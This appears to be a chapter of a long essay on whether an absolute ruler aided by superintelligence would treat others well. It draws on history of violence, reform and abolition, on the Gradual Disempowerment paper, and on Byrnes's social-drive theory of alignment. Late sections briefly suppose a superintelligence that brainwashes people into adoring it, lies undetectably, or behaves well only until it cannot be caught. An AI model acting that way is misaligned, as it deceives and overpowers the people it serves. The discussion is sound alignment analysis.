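Steady giving of about a fifth looks more like goodwill that tapers, and tapering goodwill could still be enough for an acceptable future. But these prizes were tiny compared with the fortunes in the model, so the results can't rule out generosity that appears only at much greater wealth.

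## Whether violence has declined and moral concern has widened

Psychologists have run experiments on generosity for only a few decades, too short a time to learn whether people are becoming kinder, so optimists about human values turn to history. If people grew gentler and cared about more kinds of beings as they became richer and better informed, someone with limitless wealth and a superintelligent adviser might continue in the same direction.

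In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known case that violence has declined. As Reiter explains in *Only the Dead and the Future of War* (2020), Pinker argued that violence of all kinds, from murder to war, has been falling for decades and often for centuries.

### Murder and punishment

In 1278 a panel of royal judges visited London and recorded 145 killings since the previous visit, twenty-five years earlier. Typically a quarrel had turned into a fight, often after drinking. Two of the quarrels broke out after a game of chess. If about 40,000 people lived in London, the yearly homicide rate was:

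145 / (25 × 40,000) ≈ 15 per 100,000

In *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (2003), the criminologist Manuel Eisner collected about 390 estimates of this kind from more than ninety publications. He found that homicide rates across Europe fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 50 between the fifteenth and twentieth centuries.

| Place | Earlier homicides per 100,000 a year | Later homicides per 100,000 a year |
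|---|---|---|
| England | about 20 (late Middle Ages) | about 1 (20th century) |
| Kent, counting only killings that led to a charge | 3 to 6 (from 1560) | 0.3 to 0.7 (by 1985) |
| Amsterdam | about 50 (15th century) | about 1 (19th century) |

Our World in Data's *Homicide rates over the long term* lists reasons to distrust the older figures, including incomplete records and changes in how well doctors treat wounds. If London had 80,000 people in 1278, its rate was only about 7. And if modern surgeons save three in four victims who would have died in the Middle Ages, a modern rate of 1 reflects as many deadly attacks as a medieval rate of 4. Together, these corrections would reduce a fifteenfold fall to less than a twofold one.

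Lost records, though, make the decline look smaller, because they leave medieval killings uncounted. Surgery can't explain the early part of the decline. English rates had roughly halved by 1600, and Amsterdam's had reached about 1 in the nineteenth century, before antibiotics. So the fall in everyday killing is probably real, though nobody knows its exact size.

Punishment also became milder. English law prescribed death for more than 200 offences around 1800, but for only a handful after 1861. Torture declined less steadily. The essayist Gwern points out in *The Narrowing Circle* that some northern European peoples used little torture under their own early laws and a lot under the Romans. They then went back to juries and fines, until centralising states revived Roman law and torture with it. Those states later gave up torture again. China went through even more such cycles as its dynasties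 rose and fell. Gwern also doubts that modern prisons are much kinder than flogging, and quotes an estimate that at least 50,000 American men wake up in solitary confinement every day.

### Why people might have become less violent

Pinker proposed five main causes of the decline in violence. States punished private killing, so people had less need to avenge themselves. Trade gave people a reason to keep their neighbours alive. Women gained influence in societies that men had run by codes of honour. Books and travel helped people imagine the lives of strangers. People also reasoned more about violence and came to see it as a problem they could solve.

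Eisner reports that historians of crime have mostly turned to an older theory by the sociologist Norbert Elias, which combines the first two. In his account, as states took control of force and people came to depend on one another economically, they had to plan ahead and restrain themselves, and over generations this restraint became part of their character. Eisner's evidence suggests some support for the theory, because killings by members of the elite fell disproportionately. Nobles largely stopped killing, although in medieval times they were perhaps the people most able to get away with it.

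An absolute ruler would bring this restraint with him to the throne if it has become part of people's character, but he would have no reason to hold back if people do so mainly because the police would catch them. Homicide rates have sometimes risen too quickly to fit the theory that restraint is a deep-rooted habit. Most European countries had their lowest known rates around 1950, and rates then rose for decades. In the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *US Homicide in Historical Perspective* (2024), the historian Randolph Roth argues that low homicide depends on successful nation building, and that broad forces were pushing American rates up from 2015, well before the pandemic. Habits that took centuries to form shouldn't weaken within a few years, so much of the restraint probably depends on present conditions.

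### How an argument can widen the circle

Pinker's fifth cause, reasoning, could in principle influence a ruler as well as his subjects. It also supports the claim that people have come to care about a wider range of others, as well as killing less often. In 1869 the historian W. E. H. Lecky wrote that people's benevolence at first covers only the family, then extends to a class, a nation and all humanity, and finally affects how they treat animals.

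The philosopher Peter Singer opens *The Expanding Circle* (1981) with Lecky's remark and tries to explain it. Evolution gave people a concern for relatives and for those who return favours, but people also argue. When a group is deciding how to share food, "because I want more" persuades nobody, so each person needs a reason the others could accept, one that counts everyone's hunger equally. Someone who accepts this will struggle to explain why his own tribe's hunger matters more than the next tribe's, or why a creature's species matters if it can suffer. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, which people can step onto without knowing how far up it will take them.

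The argument starts with people who have to persuade one another. An absolute ruler can say "because I want more" and get more food, and he doesn't contradict himself, because he never claimed to be impartial. But a ruler who grew up among equals would have spent decades giving reasons to other people, and he might still care whether his reasons were good.

### Whether the long peace is luck

Few wars have broken out between major powers since 1945, and historians call this period the *long peace*. Optimists have been wrong about such periods before. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of prediction methods, quotes the historian Henry Buckle, who wrote in 1858, fifty-six years before the First World War, that war was "steadily declining". He pointed out that Britain had been at peace for nearly forty years before the recent hostilities.

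It is hard to tell whether war has declined, because a few enormous wars account for most of the deaths. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset, in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), asks readers to imagine that Americans' heights varied as much as the sizes of wars, with the average unchanged. About 180 million Americans would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone could walk past tiny people for a very long time and wrongly conclude that there were no giants.

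War sizes follow a *power law*, meaning that the probability of a war with *x* battle deaths is proportional to *x*^−α. Clauset estimates α at about 1.53 for wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, so the chance that a war exceeds a given size falls in proportion to *x*^−0.53. Since 10^0.53 is about 3.4, wars above a given size are only about 3.4 times as common as wars above ten times that size.

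Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts since the year 1 that killed more than 3,000 people each. Conflicts with at least 5 million deaths came 93 years apart on average, and the gaps typically differed from that average by more than a century. Several decades without one are therefore very weak evidence that violence has declined. They concluded that the data do not show whether people have become more or less violent.

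Clauset tested the long peace more directly, using 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He counted a war as large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths, which put it in the top quarter.

| Period | Large wars | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 only | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

The period after 1940 looks much more peaceful. To test whether chance could explain this, Clauset kept the dates on which the 95 wars began but gave each war a size drawn at random from the real sizes. He repeated this many times. About 62% of the simulated histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the real one, although the model included no trend toward peace.

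A rough calculation shows why this isn't surprising. There were 24 large wars in 181 years, so we would expect about 8.5 in 64 years. If large wars arrive at random, the chance of five or fewer in a particular 64-year period is about 15%. The chance of finding such a period *somewhere* in the record is higher, because the record contains many 64-year periods.

Clauset estimates that the pattern since 1940 would have to continue for about another century after 2003 to pass the usual test for a real change. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018) quotes him as saying it would take 100 to 140 years. Even if there had been no large wars after 2003, the wait would have been only a few decades shorter.

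A test that needs so long to detect a change can easily miss a real one. Clauset accepts this, but thinks any change since 1945 can't have been dramatic. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) cites work by other researchers who do find a break, around 1950 or 1965, although one of the studies also found candidates in the 1830s, 1910 and 1994. With so many possible dates, we should be suspicious of any one of them.

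The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a gloomier conclusion in his book *Only the Dead*. According to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he found no long-term decline in how often states go to war or in how deadly their wars are. The one clear improvement came at the end of the Cold War, when the rate at which states started conflicts fell. Assuming 50 wars over the next century, he put the chance that one of them kills more than 1% of the world's population in battle at about 13%. He also found that international orders, such as the Western liberal one, keep peace among their members but make war with outsiders more likely.

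In a 2020 review of the book, two years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Reiter agreed that wars between states had not become rarer during the Cold War. But he noted that there had arguably been none since 2003, the longest such gap since before Napoleon, and wondered whether the decline Pinker described had merely started late.

### Deaths per head

Much of Pinker's case depends on dividing deaths by population. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China may have killed 13 million people when the world had about 240 million, which is equivalent to about 390 million deaths in the 2015 population of 7.2 billion. The Second World War's 73 million deaths scale up to only about 230 million, so by this measure the rebellion was worse. But Cirillo and Taleb warn that the An Lushan figure could be ten times too high, because it relied on a tax census and the rebellion may have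 reduced the number of tax collectors as well as taxpayers.

The same issue affects comparisons between small societies and large ones. Suppose a band of 100 people loses two in a raid. A country of 100 million would have to lose two million to suffer as badly per head, but large countries seldom send the same share of their people to fight. If war deaths grew with the three-quarters power of population (an exponent chosen only for illustration), the country would lose:

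2 × 1,000,000^0.75 ≈ 63,000

Its death rate would be about a thirtieth of the band's, even if its people were no gentler. *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies* cites Falk and Hildebolt, who made this sort of objection to Pinker's data.

Deaths per head are still the right measure of how safe life is, but they are a poor guide to character. A few leaders decide whether a large country fights, whereas most of the men in a small band may take part. The same work on wartime killing discusses an earlier finding by Ember and colleagues that atrocities were more common in state societies than in smaller ones. They suspected this was partly because many of the states in their sample were autocracies that relied on violent coercion. This is evidence against the idea that central power makes people gentler no matter who holds it.

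### The figures for 2025

The latest release from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, *UCDP* (2026), gives little support to the idea that the decline had merely arrived late. In 2025 there were 65 conflicts involving at least one state, the most since its records began in 1946. Eight were between states, also a record. The war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people that year, more than three times Clauset's threshold for a large war. In all, organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025.

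That is about 3 deaths per 100,000 people worldwide, well below the rate at which medieval Londoners killed one another in quarrels. So one year of many wars doesn't refute Pinker's whole case. The total also varies widely from year to year. Davies, Engström and colleagues reported in *Organized Violence 1989–2023, and the Prevalence of Organized Crime Groups* that it fell from 310,000 in 2022 to 154,000 in 2023. It then rose again.

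Most of these deaths are weak evidence about an absolute ruler, since he would have no rival to fight. The closest match is what the program calls *one-sided violence*, in which a government or an organised group deliberately kills civilians. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) reports that such deaths rose from 14,200 in 2024 to 76,500 in 2025, mainly because of massacres in the Sudanese city of El Fasher after a paramilitary force captured it. The killing continued even though the victims could no longer defend themselves. A single group caused most of the increase, so a low world average is little reassurance about what any particular ruler would do.

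### Beings that people stopped caring about

Different evidence suggests that moral concern has widened. Most countries have abolished slavery and given women the vote, and most dictators now at least pretend to be democrats, which, as Forethought notes, would have looked bizarre two hundred years ago. The World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs, finds that people tend to put less weight on tradition and survival, and more on self-expression, as their societies industrialise and then move to knowledge-based work.

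Psychologists have also tried to measure the moral circle directly. In 2016 Crimston, Bain and colleagues published the Moral Expansiveness Scale, which asks people to place thirty entities, including relatives, foreigners, criminals, animals and plants, in an inner circle of concern, an outer circle, the fringes or outside altogether. People vary greatly in how widely they draw the circles. The scale can't reveal a trend over centuries, because there are no answers from earlier centuries to compare. Respondents can also place a being in the inner circle without having to do anything for it. *The Moral Circle is not a Circle* distinguishes between how much people care about a being and how they treat it, and a questionnaire measures only the first.

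Gwern thinks the circle of moral concern may have shifted rather than grown. Gwern's main complaint is that people who see it expanding overlook the beings that have left it. The ancient Greeks took the wishes of gods seriously in matters of state, and many societies fed their dead, tended their graves and carried out their instructions. Modern people mostly do none of this.

The loss of concern for gods is a weak example if the gods never existed, since nobody was harmed. C. S. Lewis, whom Gwern quotes, made the same point in reverse about witches. People stopped executing witches because they stopped believing in them, and a man who stops setting mousetraps because he thinks there are no mice hasn't become kinder. Some of what looks like moral progress is therefore only better information. This is encouraging for the case of a ruler with a superintelligence, because an honest superintelligence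 could correct his factual mistakes, though that wouldn't help if he knew the facts and still didn't care.

The dead are a better example, because they did exist and had wishes. In 1379 William of Wykeham, a rich bishop, founded New College, Oxford, largely so that its members would pray for his soul. He provided for ten chaplains and ordered that the chapel staff be kept even if the college ran short of money. The college now has one chaplain and says two prayers a year for him. Few people would call this cruel, but it shows how people can let a promise lapse when they keep its benefits and nobody can hold them to it.

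*The Narrowing Circle (Gwern)*, a summary of the essay, asks whether people have become more moral or simply face fewer hard choices now that many live in wealth and peace. The second answer would be disappointing for most purposes, but it would be reassuring about a ruler who is permanently rich and safe, if wealth and safety really are what make people kind.

### Judging the past by what it produced

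In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse object to inferring progress from history at all. Modern people got their values from the process they are judging, so it is unsurprising that they approve of where it led.

A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a society's values move one step left or right at random each century. The average squared distance between its values at two dates then equals the number of centuries between them. Values from ten centuries ago would be at an average squared distance of 10 from today's, those from five centuries ago at 5, and those from one century ago at 1. On average, past values would seem to approach today's steadily, even though the process has no direction. People in any other century would see the same pattern in their own past.

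The objection is strong against pride in individualism or modern sexual ethics but weak against the fall in homicide, because medieval people didn't want to be murdered either. The judges of 1278 already considered killing a crime. Torture falls in between, since its victims always hated it but many of the officials who ordered it thought it was right.

Someone could also reply that Lecky described the direction of change in 1869, before women could vote in any national election, and that much of what followed fits his description. A random process has no direction to predict. But Buckle had been just as confident about war eleven years earlier, so a single success among Victorian historians is weak evidence.

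Even if the trend is real, it may have been an accident. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that modern values might be less individualistic if China had industrialised first, and much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War. The decline in homicide seems to have depended less on this kind of luck, since it happened in England, the Netherlands and Scandinavia under different governments. But these places are all in Europe and went through many of the same changes.

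Progress may also have been less complete than people think. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a total utilitarian, who would regret that families have shrunk. If American women had always averaged at least four children, over a billion Americans would now be enjoying life in a rich democracy. Most people wouldn't count smaller families as a moral failure, but anyone with firm views can find a change they consider to be for the worse, such as the growth of prisons or the spread of factory farming.

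### When the causes stop

The most important objection for amplified human values concerns the future. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that industrial societies may have adopted liberal values partly because liberal societies do better economically. If so, this economic pressure disappears once human labour has no economic value. They also think globalisation rewarded countries for sharing one another's values, because this made trade easier and war less likely. A ruler of the whole world would lack that incentive, having no other country to trade with or fear.

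Several of Pinker's causes fail for the same reason. A state can't punish the man who controls it, and trade gives him no reason to keep a neighbour alive if that neighbour produces nothing. Books, sympathy and reasoning could still influence him, as could any self-restraint he learned growing up. History therefore gives some reason to expect a ruler from a peaceful modern country to start with milder tastes than a medieval prince. It gives much less reason to expect him to keep improving for thousands of years after most of the old pressures have gone, especially if he never ages and no younger generation can replace him.

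Some of the remaining problems would be hard for him to notice. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that mistreated groups won many past reforms by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens and people who don't exist yet can't do that. Engineers might also design digital minds that enjoy their servitude and never object to it, even if the servitude is wrong. If past reforms depended mainly on pressure from the people being mistreated, a ruler could wrong such minds indefinitely.

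## Whether moral progress came from benevolence or from a balance of power

If the powerful gave way to strikes and protests only because they feared the trouble these could cause, two centuries of reform give us no reason to trust a ruler who need not fear them. But if they also gave way because they came to believe they were doing wrong, such a ruler might do the same.

The two explanations are hard to separate, because reformers who appeal to conscience usually also have many supporters, which gives them power. The most useful cases are those in which people had either power or their rulers' sympathy but little of the other.

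### Why an elite might give away the vote

During the nineteenth century, most Western countries extended the vote to poorer people, who then used it to get a larger share of the wealth. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) explains why the rich allowed this, and the explanation doesn't assume that they were kind. In this theory, the rich feared a revolution, and they extended the vote to make their promise to share wealth believable to the poor.

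A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. In most years the poor can't organise, but now and then there is a crisis in which they could overthrow the elite and end up with something worth 60 to them. The most the elite can hand over in any year is 10. It can offer 10 now and promise 10 in every later year, but nobody believes the promise, because the elite will have no reason to pay once the crowds have gone home. The poor therefore expect to be paid only in crisis years. If a crisis comes in any given year with probability *q*, and the poor value each year 5% less than the one before, the offer is worth:

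10 + (0.95 × 10*q*)/(1 − 0.95) = 10 + 190*q*

If crises come one year in ten, the offer is worth 29, and the poor do better by revolting. The vote is worth 200 to them, because they can use it to give themselves 10 every year (10/(1 − 0.95) = 200). The elite extends the vote because it would lose even more in a revolution. If crises came more often than about one year in four, the poor would accept the offer instead, since they could soon threaten the elite again.

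In this model, the poor get the vote when they are dangerous but unlikely to be dangerous again soon. A ruler with an army of obedient machines would never face a crisis, so he would have no reason to offer money or votes. Anything he gave would have to come from motives outside the model.

### The Swing riots

Britain's Great Reform Act of 1832 is a good test of the theory because the 1831 general election was almost a referendum on reform. The Whigs, led by Earl Grey, and the small group of Radicals supported reform, while nearly all the Tories opposed it. At most 3% of the English population could vote.

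Between August 1830 and the spring of 1831, farm labourers across England rose up in the Swing riots. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, mapped 2,818 of these riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. They then compared the counts with the share of seats that reformers won in 1831, allowing for how each constituency had voted in 1830.

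Places near more riots moved further towards reform. By the simplest estimate, the riots explain about half of the reformers' gains. But labourers might have rioted mainly in places that were turning against the Tories anyway. Aidt and Franck therefore used each place's travel time from the Kent village of Sevenoaks, from which the riots had spread along the roads. Travel time affected how many riots a place saw, but presumably had little other effect on what its voters thought about reform. Estimates based on travel time were much larger and could account for all of the reformers' gains. The riots also didn't predict the results of the 1830 election, which took place before most of them.

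Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, reanalysed the data and disagreed. He argues that the larger estimates appear only because the original analysis assumed that each extra riot had the same effect everywhere. Without that assumption, he finds no good support for the claim that the riots got the bill passed, or that voters acted out of fear of revolution.

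Aidt and Franck's later paper, *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, also gives fear a smaller role. It examines the House of Commons vote of March 1831, before the election, which the bill survived by 302 to 301. The paper looks at how each member voted and what had been happening in his constituency. Riots in towns had some influence, but riots in the countryside had none. Petitions and peaceful meetings mattered more than violence, and some members supported the bill because their own areas stood to gain seats. Each of these influences was strong enough to have changed two votes, which would have defeated the bill.

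The petitions aren't evidence of kindness, because a petition can either frighten a politician who hopes to be re-elected or persuade him that his constituents have a good case. We can't tell from the voting records which happened. Only persuasion would work on an absolute ruler, since he doesn't need votes.

Grey told the House of Lords that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". He and the other Whig leaders had favoured limited reform long before the riots, partly out of conviction and partly because they expected the new voters to support them. The Act raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, and the new voters owned property. The farm labourers who had rioted got nothing from it, and both parties supported putting down their rising by force.

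The threat theory also fits other countries. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats of revolution led to pre-emptive reform in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa. So extending the franchise is weak evidence for benevolence even if Saiegh is right about the Swing riots, because most of the other proposed motives are also selfish.

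### What Britain paid to stop the slave trade

The campaign against the slave trade is much better evidence for benevolence. Britain banned its own trade in 1807 and then spent about sixty years trying to stop other countries' trade. It stationed warships off West Africa and paid or bullied other governments into signing treaties. The captives on Portuguese or Brazilian ships could not pressure Britain by voting, striking or threatening its landowners.

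In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), the political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost nearly 2% of its national income a year for six decades, along with about 5,000 British lives. Much of the financial cost came from higher sugar prices and lost business rather than naval spending.

Britain may have had selfish reasons to end its slave trade. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up the trade once its sugar colonies were declining and less useful to it. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was still growing and profitable when Parliament voted to end the trade. Once British planters could no longer buy captives, they had a reason to want foreign planters stopped too. But that motive can't explain why Parliament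 voted in 1846 to phase out the extra duties on slave-grown sugar. The vote helped foreign planters and gave them more reason to buy captives while British warships were still chasing the traders. It also suggests that British concern for the captives did not extend to paying more for sugar.

Enslaved people had more leverage over slavery itself. They revolted in the French colony of Saint-Domingue in 1791, defeated several European armies and founded Haiti in 1804. Tens of thousands of people joined a revolt in Jamaica at the end of 1831, and less than two years later Parliament passed an act abolishing slavery in most of the British Empire. The revolt had made slavery look expensive and dangerous, and the Reform Act had just removed some of the planters' allies from Parliament.

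The terms of abolition closely followed the balance of power, though benevolence may have helped put abolition on the agenda. The government paid £20 million to the slave owners, who could still obstruct the law, and nothing to the people they had enslaved. Most of those people had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838.

Even the naval campaign depended on a kind of leverage, which religious opponents of slavery had and the captives did not. Kaufmann and Pape found that these voters often held the balance of power between evenly matched parties, so governments had to court them. These voters also cared less about Africans as fellow human beings than about cleansing their own country of sin.

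In *Moral Capital* (2006), Christopher Leslie Brown reaches a related conclusion about how the movement began. He points out that many Britons had disliked slavery for decades without acting against it. This changed around the time of the American Revolution, when each side accused the other of hypocrisy about liberty. Opposing slavery became a way for Britons to show that they and their empire were virtuous, and several groups of reformers took up the cause for their own reasons.

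Even if people supported the campaign to feel righteous, they still gave up money for sixty years, and the navy still freed captives. But an absolute ruler wouldn't need the support of religious voters, and nobody could safely call him a hypocrite. To do the same, he would have to care about the captives directly, or care about being righteous even when nobody could safely criticize him for failing to be.

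### Children and foreigners

Children are a harder test for the balance-of-power explanation because they have never been able to vote or revolt. The British Factory Act of 1833 banned children under nine from most textile mills, limited older children's hours and provided for inspectors to check compliance.

However, children had adults to speak for them, including parents who worked in the same mills. Landowners still dominated Parliament, and mill owners bore most of the Act's cost. Aidt and Franck list the factory reforms of 1833 among the policies that favoured the existing elite. It was therefore easier for Parliament to be kind, because it was doing so partly at other people's expense.

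Donor countries pay for foreign aid, and its recipients can't vote in those countries. Since 1970 the United Nations has asked rich countries to give 0.7% of national income, and most have never reached that figure. Governments also use aid to win allies and contracts. But it is hard to explain all spending on vaccines and famine relief by these motives, since some of the people it helps have very little to offer in return.

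In 2013, Britain reached the target of spending 0.7% of national income on aid. It cut aid to 0.5% in 2021, and in 2025 the government announced a further cut to 0.3% by 2027 to pay for defence. The people who lost clinics and food had no way to punish British politicians for the cuts.

Benevolence towards people without leverage therefore seems real but small and easy to cut. The small size might not matter much under an absolute ruler, since even a tiny share of a vast enough fortune could support everyone. The risk of cuts is more worrying, because people who depend entirely on one man's generosity need it to last for as long as he rules.

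### When states no longer need their people

Some researchers expect the same problem to arise without a dictator. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their future even if no AI ever rebelled and nobody planned to seize power. Businesses and governments would replace people with cheaper and better machines, one task at a time.

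Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why economies and states serve people at all. People steer these institutions deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. But the institutions also can't run without human workers, and Kulveit and colleagues think this less visible influence may matter even more. They say it is hard to notice because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that didn't depend on human workers.

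A state needs its people's taxes, so it has a reason to keep them productive. It also needs skilled workers and willing soldiers, which historically encouraged governments to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse monstrous orders and whose families he can't treat too badly. If everything else fails, people can revolt.

Advanced AI could remove all of these. A government could fund itself by taxing AI companies, replace its soldiers and police with machines, and detect protests before they grew. Elections might continue, but officials would increasingly rely on AI systems to write and interpret laws that few people could follow. People could lose their influence while remaining rich for a time. Machines could then outbid them for land and energy, and they would struggle to afford basic goods.

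David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper, put the idea more bluntly in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He said that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because they needed them, and that giving people freedom and property turned out to be the best way to grow.

Duvenaud thinks unemployed citizens could come to look like a nuisance. If their only income were a payment from the state, they would have good reason to campaign full-time for a larger one, and governments would have a reason to weaken their influence. The resources that support them might instead support millions of virtual beings who seemed more sympathetic and admirable, which could make keeping ordinary humans alive look wasteful.

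*Rentier states*, which live mainly off oil or other resources instead of taxing their people, already provide some evidence. Kulveit and colleagues note that such governments tend to be less answerable to their citizens and can use the money to buy the loyalty of soldiers and powerful families. That supports their argument about political rights. The evidence gives less support to the fear that people will end up destitute, because several Gulf monarchies provide their citizens with free schools and health care while hardly taxing them. But those monarchs can still be overthrown, so they may provide these services partly to prevent revolt. The foreign labourers who do much of the work there, and whom the rulers can deport, get far less.

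*Gradual Disempowerment* attributes much of the danger it describes to competition, since a country that kept people in useful roles out of affection would fall behind one that didn't. Unlike the governments in the paper, a single ruler of the world would have no rivals, so he could act on such affection without falling behind. The paper gives a good reason to think that he wouldn't have to treat people well, but it doesn't establish whether he would want to.

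Duvenaud's greatest hope is that people will have AI advisers that are loyal to them and can warn them in time. He doubts this will be enough, partly because people often see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, and partly because governments may not let citizens have AIs that could help them organise against the state. An absolute ruler would have even less reason to allow such AIs.

### Sympathy and approval

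The same dispute applies to an individual's motives. Brown's abolitionists may have felt sorry for the captives, but they also wanted to think of themselves as virtuous. Steven Byrnes, who studies AI safety at the research organisation Astera, thinks these two motives come from separate drives and that they might respond differently to power.

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes describes the brain as a learning system that comes to want whatever brings it a reward signal, as in reinforcement learning. He proposes that one circuit produces four kinds of social reward. The kind a person gets depends on whether they see someone else as a friend or an enemy, and on whether the other person is thinking about them at the time.

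| | Someone they see as a friend or admire | Someone they see as an enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Not thinking about them | *Sympathy Reward*: it feels good if the other is happy and bad if the other suffers | *Schadenfreude Reward*: it feels good if the other suffers |
| Thinking about them | *Approval Reward*: it feels good to be liked and bad to be despised | *Provocation Reward*: it feels good to pick a fight |

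The circuit is still a hypothesis, but the drives are easy to recognise from everyday life. Sympathy Reward doesn't depend on what the other person can do in return, so in principle a ruler could feel it for a beggar. Helping is one way to stop feeling bad about someone's suffering, but people can also look away, tell themselves that the sufferer is fine, or come to see the sufferer as unimportant, an enemy or less than a person. Byrnes gives indifference to the suffering of slaves as an example of sympathy failing to appear.

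He finds it more puzzling that anyone ever keeps looking. Part of his answer is that people enjoy imagining themselves as compassionate, because others would admire them for it. Sympathy therefore partly depends on Approval Reward. Without it, a ruler could easily have every slum moved out of sight, much like the dictator-game players who chose not to know how their choices affected someone else.

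Sympathy that survived on its own could be dangerous too. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes writes that a superintelligence with only Sympathy Reward might strap everyone to tables and drip heroin into them. In Byrnes's theory, people mostly don't do such things because Approval Reward also makes them want to respect others' preferences, follow shared rules and be proud of how they behave.

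Much therefore depends on whether Approval Reward still works in someone who has nothing to fear from anyone's disapproval.

### Byrnes argues with himself

Byrnes went back and forth on this for a long time, and *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* presents his doubts as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. He is mainly concerned with a machine that has human social drives, but most of the arguments also apply to a human ruler.

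The pessimist argues that a superintelligence that wanted admiration, as many people do, could brainwash everyone into adoring it, then redesign their brains so that they could adore it even more. Its honesty might fail as well. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed, which works because there is always at least a small chance of getting caught. A superintelligence could find lies that nobody would ever detect, and then it would no longer picture getting caught. On this view, Approval Reward can make people of roughly equal power cooperate, because they can catch and shame one another, but it can't make a superintelligence treat humans well.

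The optimist answers that people also care about approval they could never actually receive. Someone may want to live in a way that Jesus or a cartoon character would admire. They can't brainwash the cartoon character into liking them, since it doesn't exist, so the wish affects how they behave without giving them any reason to seek power over their judge. (The pessimist points out that some people write stories in which their favourite character compliments them. The optimist says this is very uncommon.)

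The pessimist accepts that this kind of pride may work for a while, but thinks it needs to be reinforced by real experiences of praise and blame. On this view, people who go without company for too long, or who have unchecked power over others, tend to start behaving irrationally or badly. The optimist's counterexample is Lee Kuan Yew, who governed Singapore for about thirty years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble.

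Lee's career suggests that long years in power needn't ruin someone, but it is weak evidence that a person can do without any checks. He had to win elections, even though they favoured his party. He also needed his people more than most rulers do, because Singapore had almost no natural resources and its prosperity depended on educated workers and foreign investors.

The optimist then suggests that engineers could find whatever makes people need these reminders and adjust it in a machine. The pessimist doubts this because of a dilemma about how the machine would learn. Suppose it gets its gut feelings about honesty from examples that people have labelled honest or dishonest. If it never stops learning from new labels, it will eventually meet situations so strange that the labels no longer match what people meant by honesty. If it does stop, its feelings may lose their meaning as its understanding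 of the world changes. Byrnes has no solution, but he notes that human societies face the same dilemma.

A ruler surrounded by flatterers would probably fall into the first trap, because his gut feelings would keep updating but all the feedback he got would be approval.

The optimist's best argument is based on Byrnes's own honesty. Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even by someone who wouldn't much mind. Yet disagreeing with people in public hardly bothers him when he is confident that he is right, even if he knows they will think less of him. If he simply feared disapproval, the disagreement should bother him more than the lie. The optimist concludes that Byrnes is protecting his image of himself as honest and correct, and that he would care about it in private too.

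This also distinguishes decency from caution. A ruthless machine that behaved well only to avoid getting caught would stop once it had a plan that couldn't fail, as would a ruthless politician.

Byrnes tentatively concludes that some virtuous motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in "a certain kind of setup". He says these ideas badly need more scrutiny. The evidence for the optimist's best argument is one unusually scrupulous man's account of his own mind. The lost-wallet experiments give that argument some independent support, since people seemed to return money partly to avoid seeing themselves as thieves. But those people had grown up among others who could call them thieves, and they continued to live among them afterwards.

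### What someone is proud of

Byrnes thinks the right setup depends on how a person came to be proud of a virtue. His example is Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. Bob might have taken up wine because people he admired found it impressive. Or he might have loved the taste from the start, come to admire others who loved it too, and gradually made it part of how he saw himself.

Byrnes expects pride to be less reliable when it begins with other people's opinions. If someone wants to be honest because a man called Hugh admires honesty, he will win Hugh's approval whenever he *seems* honest, which is easier to learn than being honest. With enough power, he could stop being honest altogether. Byrnes thinks his own honesty began with a dislike of feeling confused and a delight in understanding things, which grew into pride in explaining them truthfully to others. Pride of this kind still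 has a basis when nobody is watching.

Compassion might develop in a similar way. From childhood onwards, people learn the value of having compassionate people around when they need help, so they come to admire compassion and then to take pride in their own. This would give a ruler who grew up as an ordinary person an advantage over one born to absolute power who never needed help. A machine that is never weak would also lack this experience, which is a reason to worry about it.

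Byrnes admits that his plan for building such pride into a machine is convoluted. His pessimist calls it terrifying to rely on something so complicated in circumstances no mind has ever faced. But engineers could at least choose which drives to include, try to leave out Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward, and test how the machine behaves. A human ruler already has all four drives, in whatever strengths they happen to be.

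His pride is also already formed, and he may not be proud of compassion or honesty. A conqueror can be sincerely proud of never forgiving an insult or of making his country feared. If pride can survive without anyone's approval, his could too, and he would go on punishing insults long after others had lost the power to threaten him.

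## What the treatment of animals shows about power over the weak

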